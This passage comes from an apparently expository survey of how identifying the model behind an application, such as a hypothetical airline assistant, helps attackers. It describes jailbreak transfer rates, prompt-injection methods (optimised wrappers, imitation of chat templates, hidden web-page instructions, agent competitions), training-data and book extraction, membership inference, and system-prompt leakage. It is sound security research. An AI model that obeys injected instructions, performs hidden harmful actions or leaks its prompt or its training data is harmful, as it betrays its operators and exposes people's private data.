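Images did no better. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as a stand-in to prepare an image. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 26% of requests with the image and 24% without it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 20% with the image and 30% without it. The paper attributes the failure to the difference in size between the stand-in and the targets, but did not test a larger stand-in for lack of computing power.

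Other kinds of jailbreak transfer much better. In the same experiment on o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, PAIR's prompts worked on 19% and 27% of requests, and the best method's on 64% and 71%. *ICON* (2026), whose attack persuades a model over several turns of conversation, reports that prompts that worked on Claude 4.5 also worked on GPT-4o 95.9% of the time and on Llama 4 92.3% of the time. The rate from GPT-4o to Alibaba's Qwen-max was lower, at 67.9%. The paper attributes the transfer to a weakness that models share, a tendency to defer to apparent authority. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) also reports high transfer from a single open-weight model to closed ones.

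*JailBound* reports that prompts prepared on Qwen2.5-14B worked less often on closed models than on open-weight ones. They worked on 36% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30% to GPT-4.1 and 21% to Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 41 to 44% for two open-weight models from Meta and Google.

These percentages are not directly comparable, because *ICON* and the o4-mini experiment sent only prompts that had already worked on the source model, which raises the rate, while Yang and colleagues counted every request. Most of the high figures also come from the developers of the attack. The newest closed models in these figures, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in 2025.

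### When the model's name matters

Identifying the model helps an attacker little when the model is weakly protected. Prompts from many sources work on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen2, so an attacker who doesn't know that the airline uses one of them will probably succeed anyway. Identification also adds little for an attacker with a conversational jailbreak that transfers between models as well as *ICON* reports its own does.

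Identifying the model matters more when it is a well-protected closed model and the attacker relies on optimised text. Suffixes optimised on an unrelated model will almost certainly fail, and the attacker can't optimise new ones on the target itself. An attacker who knows the model's name can at least skip suffixes and turn to the vendor's interface, where methods such as Puzzler can use the model's answers.

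Most cases lie in between, with a jailbreak that works on some models some of the time. Suppose an attacker has five prompts and each has a 21% chance of working, as *JailBound*'s did on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the chances were independent, at least one would work with probability

1 − (1 − 0.21)⁵ ≈ 0.69

That is a fair chance even if the attacker never learns which model the airline uses, but it may take five suspicious messages on the airline's page. The real chance is probably lower, because a model that refuses one version of a request is more likely to refuse the next. An attacker who knows the model can try all five versions on the vendor's interface and send the airline only one that worked. Identifying the model then saves up to four visible attempts, if the airline's system prompt and filters don't stop the version that worked and the vendor doesn't close the attacker's account first.

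## Prompt injections written for a known model

Someone trying to jailbreak the airline's assistant sees every answer and can change the wording after a refusal, but the author of an indirect prompt injection usually can't do either. Suppose a hotel owner hides an instruction in the hotel's web page, telling assistants to recommend the hotel. The owner doesn't know which customer will ask about hotels, how the customer will phrase the question, or whether the application will retrieve the page. The answer goes to the customer, so if the instruction fails, the owner doesn't find out why. *Neural Exec* (Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso, 2024) assumes an attacker in this position, who controls one of the texts the application reads but doesn't know the application's task or the prompt into which it inserts the text.

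An owner who knows which model the airline uses can test the page on that model as often as they like and publish only a version that works. Many assistants may read the page, so an owner who doesn't mind which customers see the advertisement has more than one chance. But every assistant reads the same words, so wording that the airline's model ignores will fail with most of the airline's customers.

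### How models tell instructions from data

An application that reads web pages usually has a prompt with fixed instructions and gaps for outside text. Software joins the system prompt, the user's messages and the retrieved text into one sequence of tokens for the model. Short markers show where each part begins and whether it comes from the operator, the user or a tool. Each model family has its own set of markers, called a chat template.

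*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* points out that only these markers separate instructions from data. The model processes a command in a retrieved email the same way as one from the user, and whether it obeys depends on what it learned in training about text in that position. Developers therefore train models to rank instructions by source, so that the system prompt outranks the user and both outrank a web page. Developers use different templates and training examples, so one model may follow a command that another treats as part of a document.

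*ChatInject* (2025) tested an attack that formats injected text to imitate the target model's chat template, so that part of a tool's output resembles a message from someone with more authority. The attacker has to know the model, or at least its family, to know which template to copy. When the injected text was a persuasive conversation of several turns, the attack succeeded 13.8% of the time on average without the imitation and 45.6% with it. The imitation made xAI's Grok-2 only slightly easier to attack, probably because its template has hardly any role markers to copy.

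Removing the exact markers from incoming text may not stop an injection. In *Neural Exec*, Pasquini and colleagues barred their optimiser from using them, but on Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and OpenChat 3.5 it still produced strings that resembled them.

### The demonstration on HuggingChat

In an appendix to the *LLMmap* paper, Pasquini and colleagues identified the model behind their own copy of HuggingChat and then carried out a prompt injection against it. The copy ran on Phi-3-mini-128k-instruct, which has 3.8 billion parameters. HuggingChat has no system prompt by default, so they added one at random from their test collection and left the other settings unchanged.

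Acting as an attacker who didn't know the model, they typed LLMmap's eight questions into the chat window and gave the replies to the tool in its open-set mode. The tool listed the five closest models, with the correct version first. This was an easier case for LLMmap because Phi-3-mini-128k was among the 42 models in its training data.

They then downloaded Phi-3-mini and used the Neural Exec method to prepare the injection. The method searches for a wrapper, which is text placed before and after an instruction to make the model follow it. The same wrapper is meant to work with any instruction, so an attacker can prepare it once and choose the instruction later. The wrapper for Phi-3-mini is mostly fragments of words and code, but it also contains the marker that opens a user's turn in Phi-3's template.

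Finally, they put the wrapper on a simulated web page, around an instruction to promote an invented cryptocurrency. The page covered a subject the victim was likely to search for. When the victim asked about it, HuggingChat retrieved the page along with others and recommended the cryptocurrency in its answer.

Pasquini and colleagues give no failure rate for this attack. They also didn't try an ordinary handwritten injection on the same page, so Phi-3-mini might have obeyed that too. They refer to *Neural Exec* for this comparison, but *Neural Exec* tested other models.

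### Optimised and handwritten injections

Pasquini and colleagues define a perfect wrapper in *Neural Exec* by the condition

LLM( Σ( Υ(α) ) ) ≡ LLM( α )

Here, α is the attacker's instruction, Υ is the wrapper and Σ is the application's prompt, which the wrapped instruction is inserted into. The sign ≡ means that the two answers have the same meaning, even if the wording differs. The model should respond to the whole prompt as if it had received only the attacker's instruction. This condition has to hold for every instruction and every prompt, since the attacker can't see the application's prompt.

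The optimiser looks for a wrapper that raises the probability of the model giving the desired answer, averaged over a large collection of sample prompts and instructions. It can't search directly for wrappers that succeed, because an answer either meets the condition or doesn't, so a near miss looks like any other failure. The probability has to come from a particular model, so the method needs that model's parameters and produces a wrapper fitted to it.

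The researchers optimised wrappers for Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and OpenChat 3.5. They tested these on 100 new combinations of prompt and instruction and compared them with 12 handwritten wrappers from earlier research and blog posts. The optimised wrappers succeeded 91% of the time on average, and on each model they succeeded at least twice as often as the best handwritten one. The gap was widest on OpenChat 3.5, which resisted the handwritten wrappers unusually well. An attack counted as a success if the model did what the attacker wanted and also completed its original task. A language model judged success, after the researchers had checked its judgement on 20 examples.

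An injection also has to reach the model. Applications with retrieval cut web pages into chunks, often at line breaks, and pass on only those that best match the user's question. Handwritten wrappers tend to contain line breaks, so the software often splits them from the instruction. The optimised wrappers fit on one line, and the optimiser favours wording that barely changes the apparent topic of the surrounding passage. In a simulation with chunks of 500 characters, a common setting, the optimised wrappers arrived whole about 80% of the time. This advantage depends on how the application cuts and selects text, not on knowing the language model.

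These numbers allow a rough estimate of how often the full chain would succeed. Suppose LLMmap identifies the model 91% of the time, as it did in open-set mode for models from its training data, the injection survives retrieval 80% of the time, and the model then obeys 91% of the time. If these chances are independent, the result is

0.91 × 0.80 × 0.91 ≈ 0.66

The three figures come from different experiments on different models. The estimate assumes that the victim searches for the right subject and that the search engine returns the attacker's page, and it leaves out any filter or limit on what the application may do.

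Wrappers did much worse on models they weren't optimised for. The one for OpenChat 3.5 did worse than the best handwritten wrapper on two of the three other open-weight models. When the researchers started the optimiser from a handwritten wrapper instead of random text, the result was slightly less effective on its target model but worked much better on other models. The OpenChat wrapper made this way beat the handwritten ones by 170% on the other open-weight models.

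Further training didn't remove the weakness. The researchers tried a wrapper made for Mistral-7B on five popular derivatives of that model. Its success rate varied, but it always beat the best handwritten wrapper. An attacker who has identified only the base model behind the airline's model may therefore still gain from preparing an injection on that base model, as Tan and colleagues did with jailbreaks.

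Knowing the model's family can be enough to write an effective injection without an optimiser. The researchers wrote a new wrapper by hand from patterns the optimised ones shared, and it beat the older handwritten ones on all five models they tried. On the February 2024 version of ChatGPT-4, it succeeded about five times as often as the older ones. When they added an imitation of the Mistral family's marker, it came close to the optimised wrappers on Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B.

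They also ran a harmless test on the live HuggingChat service. One of them hid an instruction on his own home page, in a wrapper prepared for Mixtral-8x7B, telling the assistant to deny that he existed. When he asked the assistant who he was, it followed the instruction. The same text worked on the other chat models on the service, including Llama-2-70B. The text transferred better than the controlled tests would suggest, but the result comes from a handful of conversations.

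### Agents that can act

In these tests, the attacker only had to change what a model wrote, whereas an attack on an agent has to make it do something specific, such as sending an email to a particular address, which may take several steps. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces, banks, travel sites and messaging services in which a program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's action. For 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal, it compared GCG with TAP, in which another language model writes the injections and revises them based on the target's responses.

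On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, TAP succeeded about 45% of the time and GCG about 24%, both better than a plain instruction. A version of GCG that chose replacement words at random did about as well as the original, so the gradients contributed little. For attacks on agents, being able to query the model privately seems to matter more than having its parameters. An attacker who knows the name of a closed model can also query it privately, through the vendor's interface.

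The experiment also included GPT-5 as a closed target. Injections that GCG had optimised on open-weight models worked on it less than 1% of the time, while those that TAP wrote using GPT-5's own responses worked about 4.7% of the time. Over four runs, TAP found at least one working injection for 30% of the combinations. The 30% figure is relevant to an attacker who can test injections beforehand and plant one that worked, while an attacker who plants an untested injection should expect a success rate closer to 4.7%.

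Different kinds of injection also worked on the two models. Qwen3-4B often obeyed injections that claimed special authority and told it to drop the user's task. GPT-5 mostly ignored these. The injections that succeeded on GPT-5 looked like a natural part of the task, such as payment details on a bill that the user had asked it to read. GPT-5 also often asked the user for more details before acting, which stopped many attacks.

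But knowing the model was not enough. When the researchers prepared one injection for use across many tasks, it never worked on GPT-5 in the travel setting, which they had left out of the preparation. The success rate of these general-purpose injections on GPT-5 also fell from 4.7% to 0.4% when GPT-5-mini wrote them instead of GPT-5.

### Moving injections between 13 models

The largest comparison comes from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against agents running on 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final answer. Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini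 2.5 Pro.

The organisers hid the models' names, so participants learned about a model only from its responses. The competition therefore didn't test whether a name by itself helps. But the organisers also repeated 2,679 successful attacks on every model, which shows how well an injection adjusted to one model works on others. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Attacks that had worked on | Repeated on Claude Opus 4.5 | Repeated on other models |
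|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50 | 44 to 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10 | 12 to 69 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1 to 5 | over 10 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0 | 1 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25 to 64 on weaker models |

Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model, and attacks from the whole collection succeeded on it only 2.5% of the time on average. An injection that had already worked on Opus was at least ten times as likely to succeed there as one that had worked on GPT-5 or Grok 4. An attacker who knows that the airline uses Opus can test injections on Anthropic's interface until one works, and then expect the success rate in the top row of the table. That rate is a rough estimate because only 44 of the repeated attacks had originally worked on Opus.

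Against weaker models, the advantage of knowing the model largely disappears. Attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded on other models about as often as attacks that had already worked on those models did when repeated. For many models, the repeated attacks succeeded at least 50% of the time. An attacker who has a few injections that worked on Opus doesn't need to know whether the airline uses Qwen3 VL or Amazon's Nova.

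Training a model to resist injections didn't necessarily make it hard to attack. Meta trained SecAlign-70B, one of the 13 models, to resist them. Dziemian and colleagues count it among the open-weight models, which were generally less robust, and successful attacks on it rose sharply partway through the competition. The researchers suggest that participants had found a strategy that worked and kept using it. Because the model's parameters are public, an attacker can also optimise injections to get past its training. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* mentions two white-box methods that bypass this kind of protection, although their developers didn't test them on agents.

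The competition's figures describe models from 2025. Gray Swan has repeated the competition with new scenarios, as late as August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the company Reflection. Participants also had an easier task than a real attacker because they saw the conversation up to the injection and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

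### When a generic injection is enough

Other studies found the same one-way pattern. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), which is unrelated to the TRAP test for identifying models, reports that injections that succeeded on GPT-5 also succeeded on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that succeeded on DeepSeek-R1. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an earlier agent competition, also found that attacks on robust models transferred best. Models from the same company, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, tended to share weaknesses, so identifying the vendor alone may help an attacker choose an attack.

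An attacker who can't identify the model can sensibly prepare on the most resistant one available. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) tested this for authors who hide instructions in a scientific paper in case the reviewer uses a language model. These authors don't know which model that is and can't question it. Instructions optimised on GPT-5 raised GPT-5's review scores by 2.23 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 2.19 and DeepSeek-Chat's by 2.72. Instructions optimised on DeepSeek-Chat raised GPT-5's scores by only 0.15 points, and those optimised on Gemini raised them by 1.04. An author who prepared on GPT-5 therefore lost almost nothing by not knowing the reviewer's model.

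Attackers can also prepare an injection on several models at once. *ObliInjection* (2025) found that injections carried over to an unknown model much better when they were optimised on more stand-in models. It also optimised injections using the word probabilities that GPT-4o's interface returns, and these succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Flash 87.3% of the time. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), injections prepared on GPT-5-nano carried over to five other models about as well as those from a method designed for transfer. These results seem to conflict with the near-total failure of GCG's injections outside the Qwen family. The method and the targets probably both contribute to the difference, since GCG's injections were optimised on only one small model and *ObliInjection* didn't require an agent to complete a precise action.

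The measurements suggest that tailoring an injection to the model still helps against the best-protected models, and that tailoring now consists mainly of testing injections on the model and keeping those that work. Against most other models, a good injection taken from a stronger model works nearly as well. Formatting is a partial exception, because a generic injection can't imitate every template. Dziemian and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in attacks that insert fake reasoning. These attacks were the most successful type in the competition but did less well than other types when the organisers transferred them between models, perhaps because the format of reasoning differs between models.

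An attacker also needs to know much about an agent that the model's name doesn't reveal. For instance, an injection may have to refer to the right tool and booking number to make the airline's assistant cancel a booking. Competition participants could see many such details, but Dziemian and colleagues note that a real attacker would have to find them out separately. The application's system prompt may contain some of them, which gives the attacker a reason to extract it first.

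## Extracting private data from a known model

An attacker might try to get four kinds of private data out of the airline's assistant: the system prompt, passages from the text that the model's developer trained it on, parts of the airline's customer-service transcripts if the airline trained the model further on them, and the messages that other customers are sending. How much it helps to know the model's name depends on which of these the attacker wants.

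### Text from the developer's training data

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction, two terms people often use interchangeably. A model has memorised training text if its parameters store the text in some form. Extraction happens when the model writes the text out. Researchers usually measure memorisation through extraction, so they need a rule to exclude coincidental matches. The standard rule counts only matches of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, chose 50 by comparing recent news articles with an older collection of training text. Apart from quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled this to be safe.

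They also defined two kinds of memorisation, which differ in what the attacker knows. Gen(p) is the text the model produces from the prompt p, and x is a passage from the training data.

- x is extractable if an attacker without the training data can construct a prompt p such that Gen(p) = x.
- x is discoverable if Gen(p) = x when p is the text that comes just before x in the training data.

Anyone with a downloaded copy of a model and its training text can test which passages are discoverable and which are extractable. Nasr and colleagues did this for GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters and public training data. In a sample of about 16,600 passages, 30.1% were discoverable and 14.5% were extractable. The extraction attack found only about a third of the discoverable passages, even though the model had generated several hundred billion tokens. An attacker who can guess how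 a passage begins therefore has a large advantage over one who samples at random.

The amount of memorised text varies widely between models. Researchers had 18 models continue short snippets of Wikipedia, generating a billion tokens with almost every model. For models with undisclosed training data, they looked for memorised passages by comparing the output with 9 terabytes of public web text. Mistral-7B produced 13 times as many distinct memorised passages as Falcon-7B, a model of the same size. The researchers think this gap is too large to be explained only by Mistral's training data overlapping more with the comparison text. An attacker who knows which model an application uses can therefore roughly estimate how much memorised text there is to extract.

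Some of the memorised text is personal. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers gave GPT-J an empty email header 5,000 times. Its replies contained 374 different email addresses (averaged over three runs) from the energy company Enron's emails, which GPT-J was trained on. The researchers counted an address only if it appeared in the training data, because a model asked for an email address will almost always produce something that looks like one.

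None of this exposes the messages of the airline's customers, because the developer trained the model before the airline put its assistant online, and answering messages doesn't change the model's parameters. The people at risk are those whose text the developer collected, such as Enron's employees. Customers' messages can enter a model's parameters only if someone trains it on them.

If the airline's assistant runs on an open-weight model, the attacker can download a copy that contains the same memorised text and has no filter or query limit. Querying the assistant as well is useful only to someone who wants to show that the airline's product reveals the text, for example in a copyright dispute.

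If the airline runs a derivative of the model, the copy may also overstate what the assistant would reveal. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) tested StarCoder2-15B, an open-weight programming model, which initially reproduced 45.5% of a set of passages from its training data. After further training, with three passes through a new dataset, it could no longer reproduce 30% of the passages it had got right. Most of the memorised text survived, so the copy is still a useful guide.

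### Training data in closed models

Nasr and colleagues also extracted training data from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. With ordinary prompts, only 0.02% of the tokens belonged to memorised passages, compared with 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation. They then found an unusual request that made ChatGPT stop replying in its chat style and produce raw text, some of it copied from its training data. For $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained memorised personal information, such as a person's email signature with contact details.

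"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" describes the clearest case in which the model's identity decided whether an extraction attack worked. A request to repeat one word forever made GPT-3.5 Turbo output its training data, but failed on every other commercial model the researchers tried. They reported the attack to OpenAI in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing.

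Related models can also show what a closed model has memorised. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and gave the models all but the last 50 tokens of each. GPT-3.5 Turbo completed 3.5% of the passages exactly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct completed 75%. Chat training had evidently hidden the text without removing it. An attacker who knows which closed model an application uses can look for a less restricted related model on the same vendor's interface.

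An attacker can also use an unrelated open-weight model to choose which texts to try to extract. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover books from four closed models through their vendors' interfaces, mainly choosing books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If the continuation was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. The table shows the results for one run per model on the first Harry Potter book. The last column is the percentage of the book that the model reproduced almost word for word, counting only long passages.

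| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of the book |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0 |

These are the best results, and the researchers warn against ranking the models by them because they used different settings for each. They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered at most 10% of the text. All four models date from 2025, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat application by the end of November that year. The experiment doesn't measure how much knowing the model helps an attacker, but the table suggests that an attacker who knows it can tell whether to expect to send one request or thousands.

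An attacker who knows the name of a closed model can also pay its vendor to fine-tune it, if the vendor sells that service, even though a visitor to the airline's help page can't retrain the assistant itself. Cooper describes an experiment in which Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface, which weakened its refusals, and then recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles that OpenAI had trained it on earlier.

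Researchers disagree about how much this method can recover. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, claims that further training made closed models reproduce up to 85 to 90% of some books. Cooper, who co-wrote the ChatGPT and book studies above, rejects that figure for two main reasons. First, it counts matches as short as five words, which can easily be coincidence. For a book of 300 excerpts, the researchers would have generated 30,000 answers, about 100 times as much text as the book itself, and any of them could contain a matching phrase. Second, the prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages, which may have given away some of the wording. Cooper accepts that some longer matches, running to hundreds of words, are genuine, and finds it plausible that further training could reveal a great deal of memorised text.

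Training data can also contain passwords and keys that programmers left in public code. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that needs only the target's text output, so its main use is against closed models. The researchers trained a substitute model on the target's answers, much as Mu and colleagues did for jailbreaks, and searched the substitute for keys. Their method improved recovery by up to 25% over earlier methods and raised the rate of real keys by a factor of up to 2.6. They also recovered credentials, which they masked, from three deployed models. Here too, the victims are people with no connection to the application, in this case the owners of the keys.

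### What the operator taught a derivative

If the airline fine-tunes the model on its transcripts, its customers' words affect the parameters. An attacker who knows the base model can compare it with the fine-tuned version. Text that the fine-tuned version assigns a much higher probability than the base model does is probably related to the data the airline added.

Asking a fine-tuned model directly for its training data doesn't recover much. In *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Li and Wang (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a public set of questions and answers, then asked it 10,000 of the questions. It never gave the exact answer from the training data. But when they supplied the correct answer up to a given point, the model predicted the next token correctly 83% of the time. It had learned the answers, but one different word near the beginning was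 enough to change the rest of its reply.

Their attack therefore looks for places in the derivative's output where no next word was clearly the most likely, and has the derivative continue from there with the second most likely word. It also generates continuations from a base model. It keeps the derivative's continuation that is closest to the base model's and the one least like the derivative's others. The attacker needs the probability of each word and already has part of each training record, such as the question without the answer. Li and Wang checked 14 services that offer models through an interface, and all but one provided these probabilities or planned to.

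They also tested an attacker who has the wrong base model. The derivative in this test was Llama-2-7B trained on 3,000 mathematics problems with solutions. Scores are in BLEU, which measures how closely the wording of two texts matches on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Base model used for comparison | Match with the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated direct questions | none | 0.387 |
| Li and Wang's attack | Llama-2-7B (the true base) | 0.465 |
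| Li and Wang's attack | Gemma-7B | 0.463 |
| Li and Wang's attack | ChatGLM3-6B | 0.455 |

The attack improved on direct questioning by 0.078 with the true base, 0.076 with Gemma-7B and 0.068 with ChatGLM3-6B, so identifying the base added almost nothing. This is probably because the comparison only needs a model that hasn't seen the airline's data, which is true of many models. However, the test had only 100 questions on one subject, which all three base models probably knew fairly well. The difference might be larger for a specialised subject.

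Membership inference is the simpler task of testing whether a particular record was in the training data. For example, someone with a copy of a customer's complaint to the airline could try to determine whether it was among the transcripts used to train the airline's model.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, start from the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a token. The loss is high when the token is surprising. For each token j in the record, they compute

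Δ_j = ℓ_j^R − ℓ_j^T

where ℓ_j^R is the loss of the reference model, normally the base, and ℓ_j^T is the loss of the derivative. A positive difference means that the further training made the token less surprising. The obvious test averages Δ_j over the whole record, but a few extreme values can dominate the average. Medical training, for example, makes medical terms much less surprising in every medical text, including those that weren't in the training data.

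Chen and colleagues avoid this by sliding a window of w tokens along a record of n tokens and counting how often the derivative does better:

T(w) = (1/(n − w + 1)) Σ_i 1[ Σ_{j in window i} Δ_j > 0 ]

Each window counts as one vote, however large the difference in it. The final score is the average of T(w) over several window sizes. Across eleven datasets, the method reached an average AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier method. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of records outside the training data, it recognised 14.6% of those inside, up from 5.2%. That rate is too low to check any one complaint reliably, but someone with thousands of records could find many that the airline had used in training.

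The base model is the natural reference for this test because the difference then isolates what the operator's training changed. Chen and colleagues report that their method still beats earlier ones when the reference is a mismatched model, so the attacker can proceed without knowing the base. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) also uses the base as its reference and runs each model once per record, compared with about 42 and 101 runs for two earlier methods.

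*LoRA-Leak* (2025) found that the base model was the best reference for derivatives trained with LoRA, and that replacing it sometimes made the attack worse. The replacements were models that the researchers had trained further on news articles or on the target's own output. The result is therefore limited evidence for the value of identifying the base, because it doesn't show what an attacker loses by choosing an unrelated one.

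Other researchers compare a derivative with its base model to find out what someone trained the derivative to do. These methods are meant for auditors, but an attacker could use them too.

- *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the two models' internal representations of the first few tokens of unrelated text. The difference often reveals the subject of the training. The method needs the parameters of both models.
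- *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) needs only the probabilities that the two models give for each next token, and recovers planted facts word for word. It also found an invented character whom nobody had meant to include. The language model that wrote the training data had kept using the same character, and the derivative had memorised it.
- *Diff Mining* (2026) also compares the models' scores for each possible next token, over many texts, and ranks the tokens by how much the further training favoured them.

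All three methods assume that the user knows the base model, and it seems that no one has published how much they recover with the wrong one. They also work best on models fine-tuned narrowly on one subject, which is the kind their developers studied. If an airline mixed its transcripts with general instructions, the transcripts might leave fainter traces in the model.

For these attacks, the attacker's access matters more than knowing which base model the application uses. Methods that compare models need probabilities or parameters, but a visitor to the airline's help page sees only text. These methods are realistic if the airline publishes its derivative model or sells access to it through an interface that returns probabilities. A visitor who has identified the base model can still ask the application questions and compare its answers with those from a copy of the base, but in Li and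 Wang's experiments, direct questions recovered the least private data.

### The system prompt

A copy of the model doesn't contain the airline's system prompt, so the attacker has to get it from the live assistant. Knowing which model the assistant uses can help only in choosing what to ask.

In *Raccoon*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected the instructions of 197 customised versions of ChatGPT that users had published, and gave them as system prompts to seven models. They tried 42 requests for the prompt, three from each of 14 categories, such as asking for a translation of the instructions or hiding the request in code. They also tried ten combinations of these techniques. An attack counted as successful if the answer reproduced more than 80% of the prompt, with the words in the right order. They ran each attack with and without a defence, a passage in the system prompt telling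 the model not to reveal its instructions. The table gives the success rate of the best attack on each model, in per cent, with the defended figures averaged over 14 such passages.

| Model | No defence | Defended, single technique | Defended, combined techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 94 | 92 | 90 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 95 | 90 | 90 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 91 | 61 | 77 |
| Gemini Pro | 95 | 60 | 80 |
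| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 94 | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 84 | 26 | 53 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 99 | 3 | 5 |

Without a defence, every model revealed its prompt to at least one attack most of the time, so an attacker would gain little from identifying the model. With a defence, an attack's success depended heavily on the model and even on its release date. The November 2023 release of GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted single techniques far better than the releases before and after it. An attacker who learns that the airline runs on Mixtral can expect to get the prompt, but may decide not to try if it runs on GPT-4. These models are now old, and their success rates are a poor guide to those of 2026 models.

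Wang and colleagues tried every attack on every model and reported the best one, so they did not measure how much identifying the model helps an attacker. An attacker who knows the model could first test all 42 requests on it with an imitation of the airline's prompt and send the airline only the most promising, while an attacker who doesn't might have to send many before one works. There seems to be no published comparison of the two.

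PLeak, an attack that Hui and colleagues published in 2024, uses stand-in models to prepare requests that make an application leak its prompt. According to *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), PLeak showed that commercial applications often leak their prompts because they filter the model's output inconsistently. If the application runs on an open-weight model, an attacker who has identified it can use the same model as the stand-in. Whether that improves the result depends on how well the requests transfer between models, which varies widely among jailbreaks.

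An attacker can use a stolen system prompt to copy the product. They can also add it to their copy of the model and test jailbreaks and injections under the airline's instructions, which makes the tests more like attacks on the real application.

### Other customers' messages

A customer's messages are normally harder to extract than the system prompt, because the model doesn't store them and the application doesn't include them in anyone else's conversation. One attack can still extract them by exploiting the way some models process several conversations together.

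In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Servers usually process messages from several users in one batch. In one version of the design, each expert picks a limited number of tokens from the whole batch, so one user's tokens can displace another's and slightly change the answer the other user receives. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) used this effect to work out another user's prompt from the attacker's own answers. The paper demonstrated the attack on a two-layer version of Mixtral, which is far smaller than commercial models.

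This attack requires knowing the model's architecture, which the attacker can look up by name if the model is open-weight. It also requires the attacker's messages to be in the same batch as the victim's, and the model's experts to choose their tokens in this way. An attacker who learns that the airline uses a mixture-of-experts model would still have to find out how its server groups messages, which they can't learn from the model's name.

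## How a concentrated market changes the attacker's odds

An attacker has some idea of which model the airline's assistant runs on before sending it a message, because a few vendors supply most of the market. Market shares can serve as the attacker's prior, but how good that prior is depends on what the publishers of those figures counted.

### Who supplies the models

According to *2026* (2026), the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures' annual study of business spending on AI, Anthropic receives 55% of what companies pay for language models through APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Their combined share rose from 88% to 95% in a year. Open-weight models account for 4% of spending but 19% of usage.

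The Chinese journalist 岳 reports in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026) that the Menlo Ventures study draws on a September survey of almost 400 decision-makers at American companies. Gülen (2025) describes Menlo Ventures as a major investor in Anthropic, which gives it a stake in the result. Another venture firm, a16z, also found a company it had invested in to be the leader. Its January 2026 survey of 100 of the world's largest companies put OpenAI first, with about 56% of spending. The dates don't explain the disagreement, since Menlo Ventures already had Anthropic ahead in 2025, by 40% to 27%.

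Payment records don't rely on survey answers. Ramp, a financial platform, counts how many of its American business customers pay each AI company by card or invoice. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8% paid Anthropic in October, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, while 56.8% paid for AI of any kind. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is about half of those that paid for any AI. So the airline's assistant could run on Claude even if the airline is an OpenAI customer.

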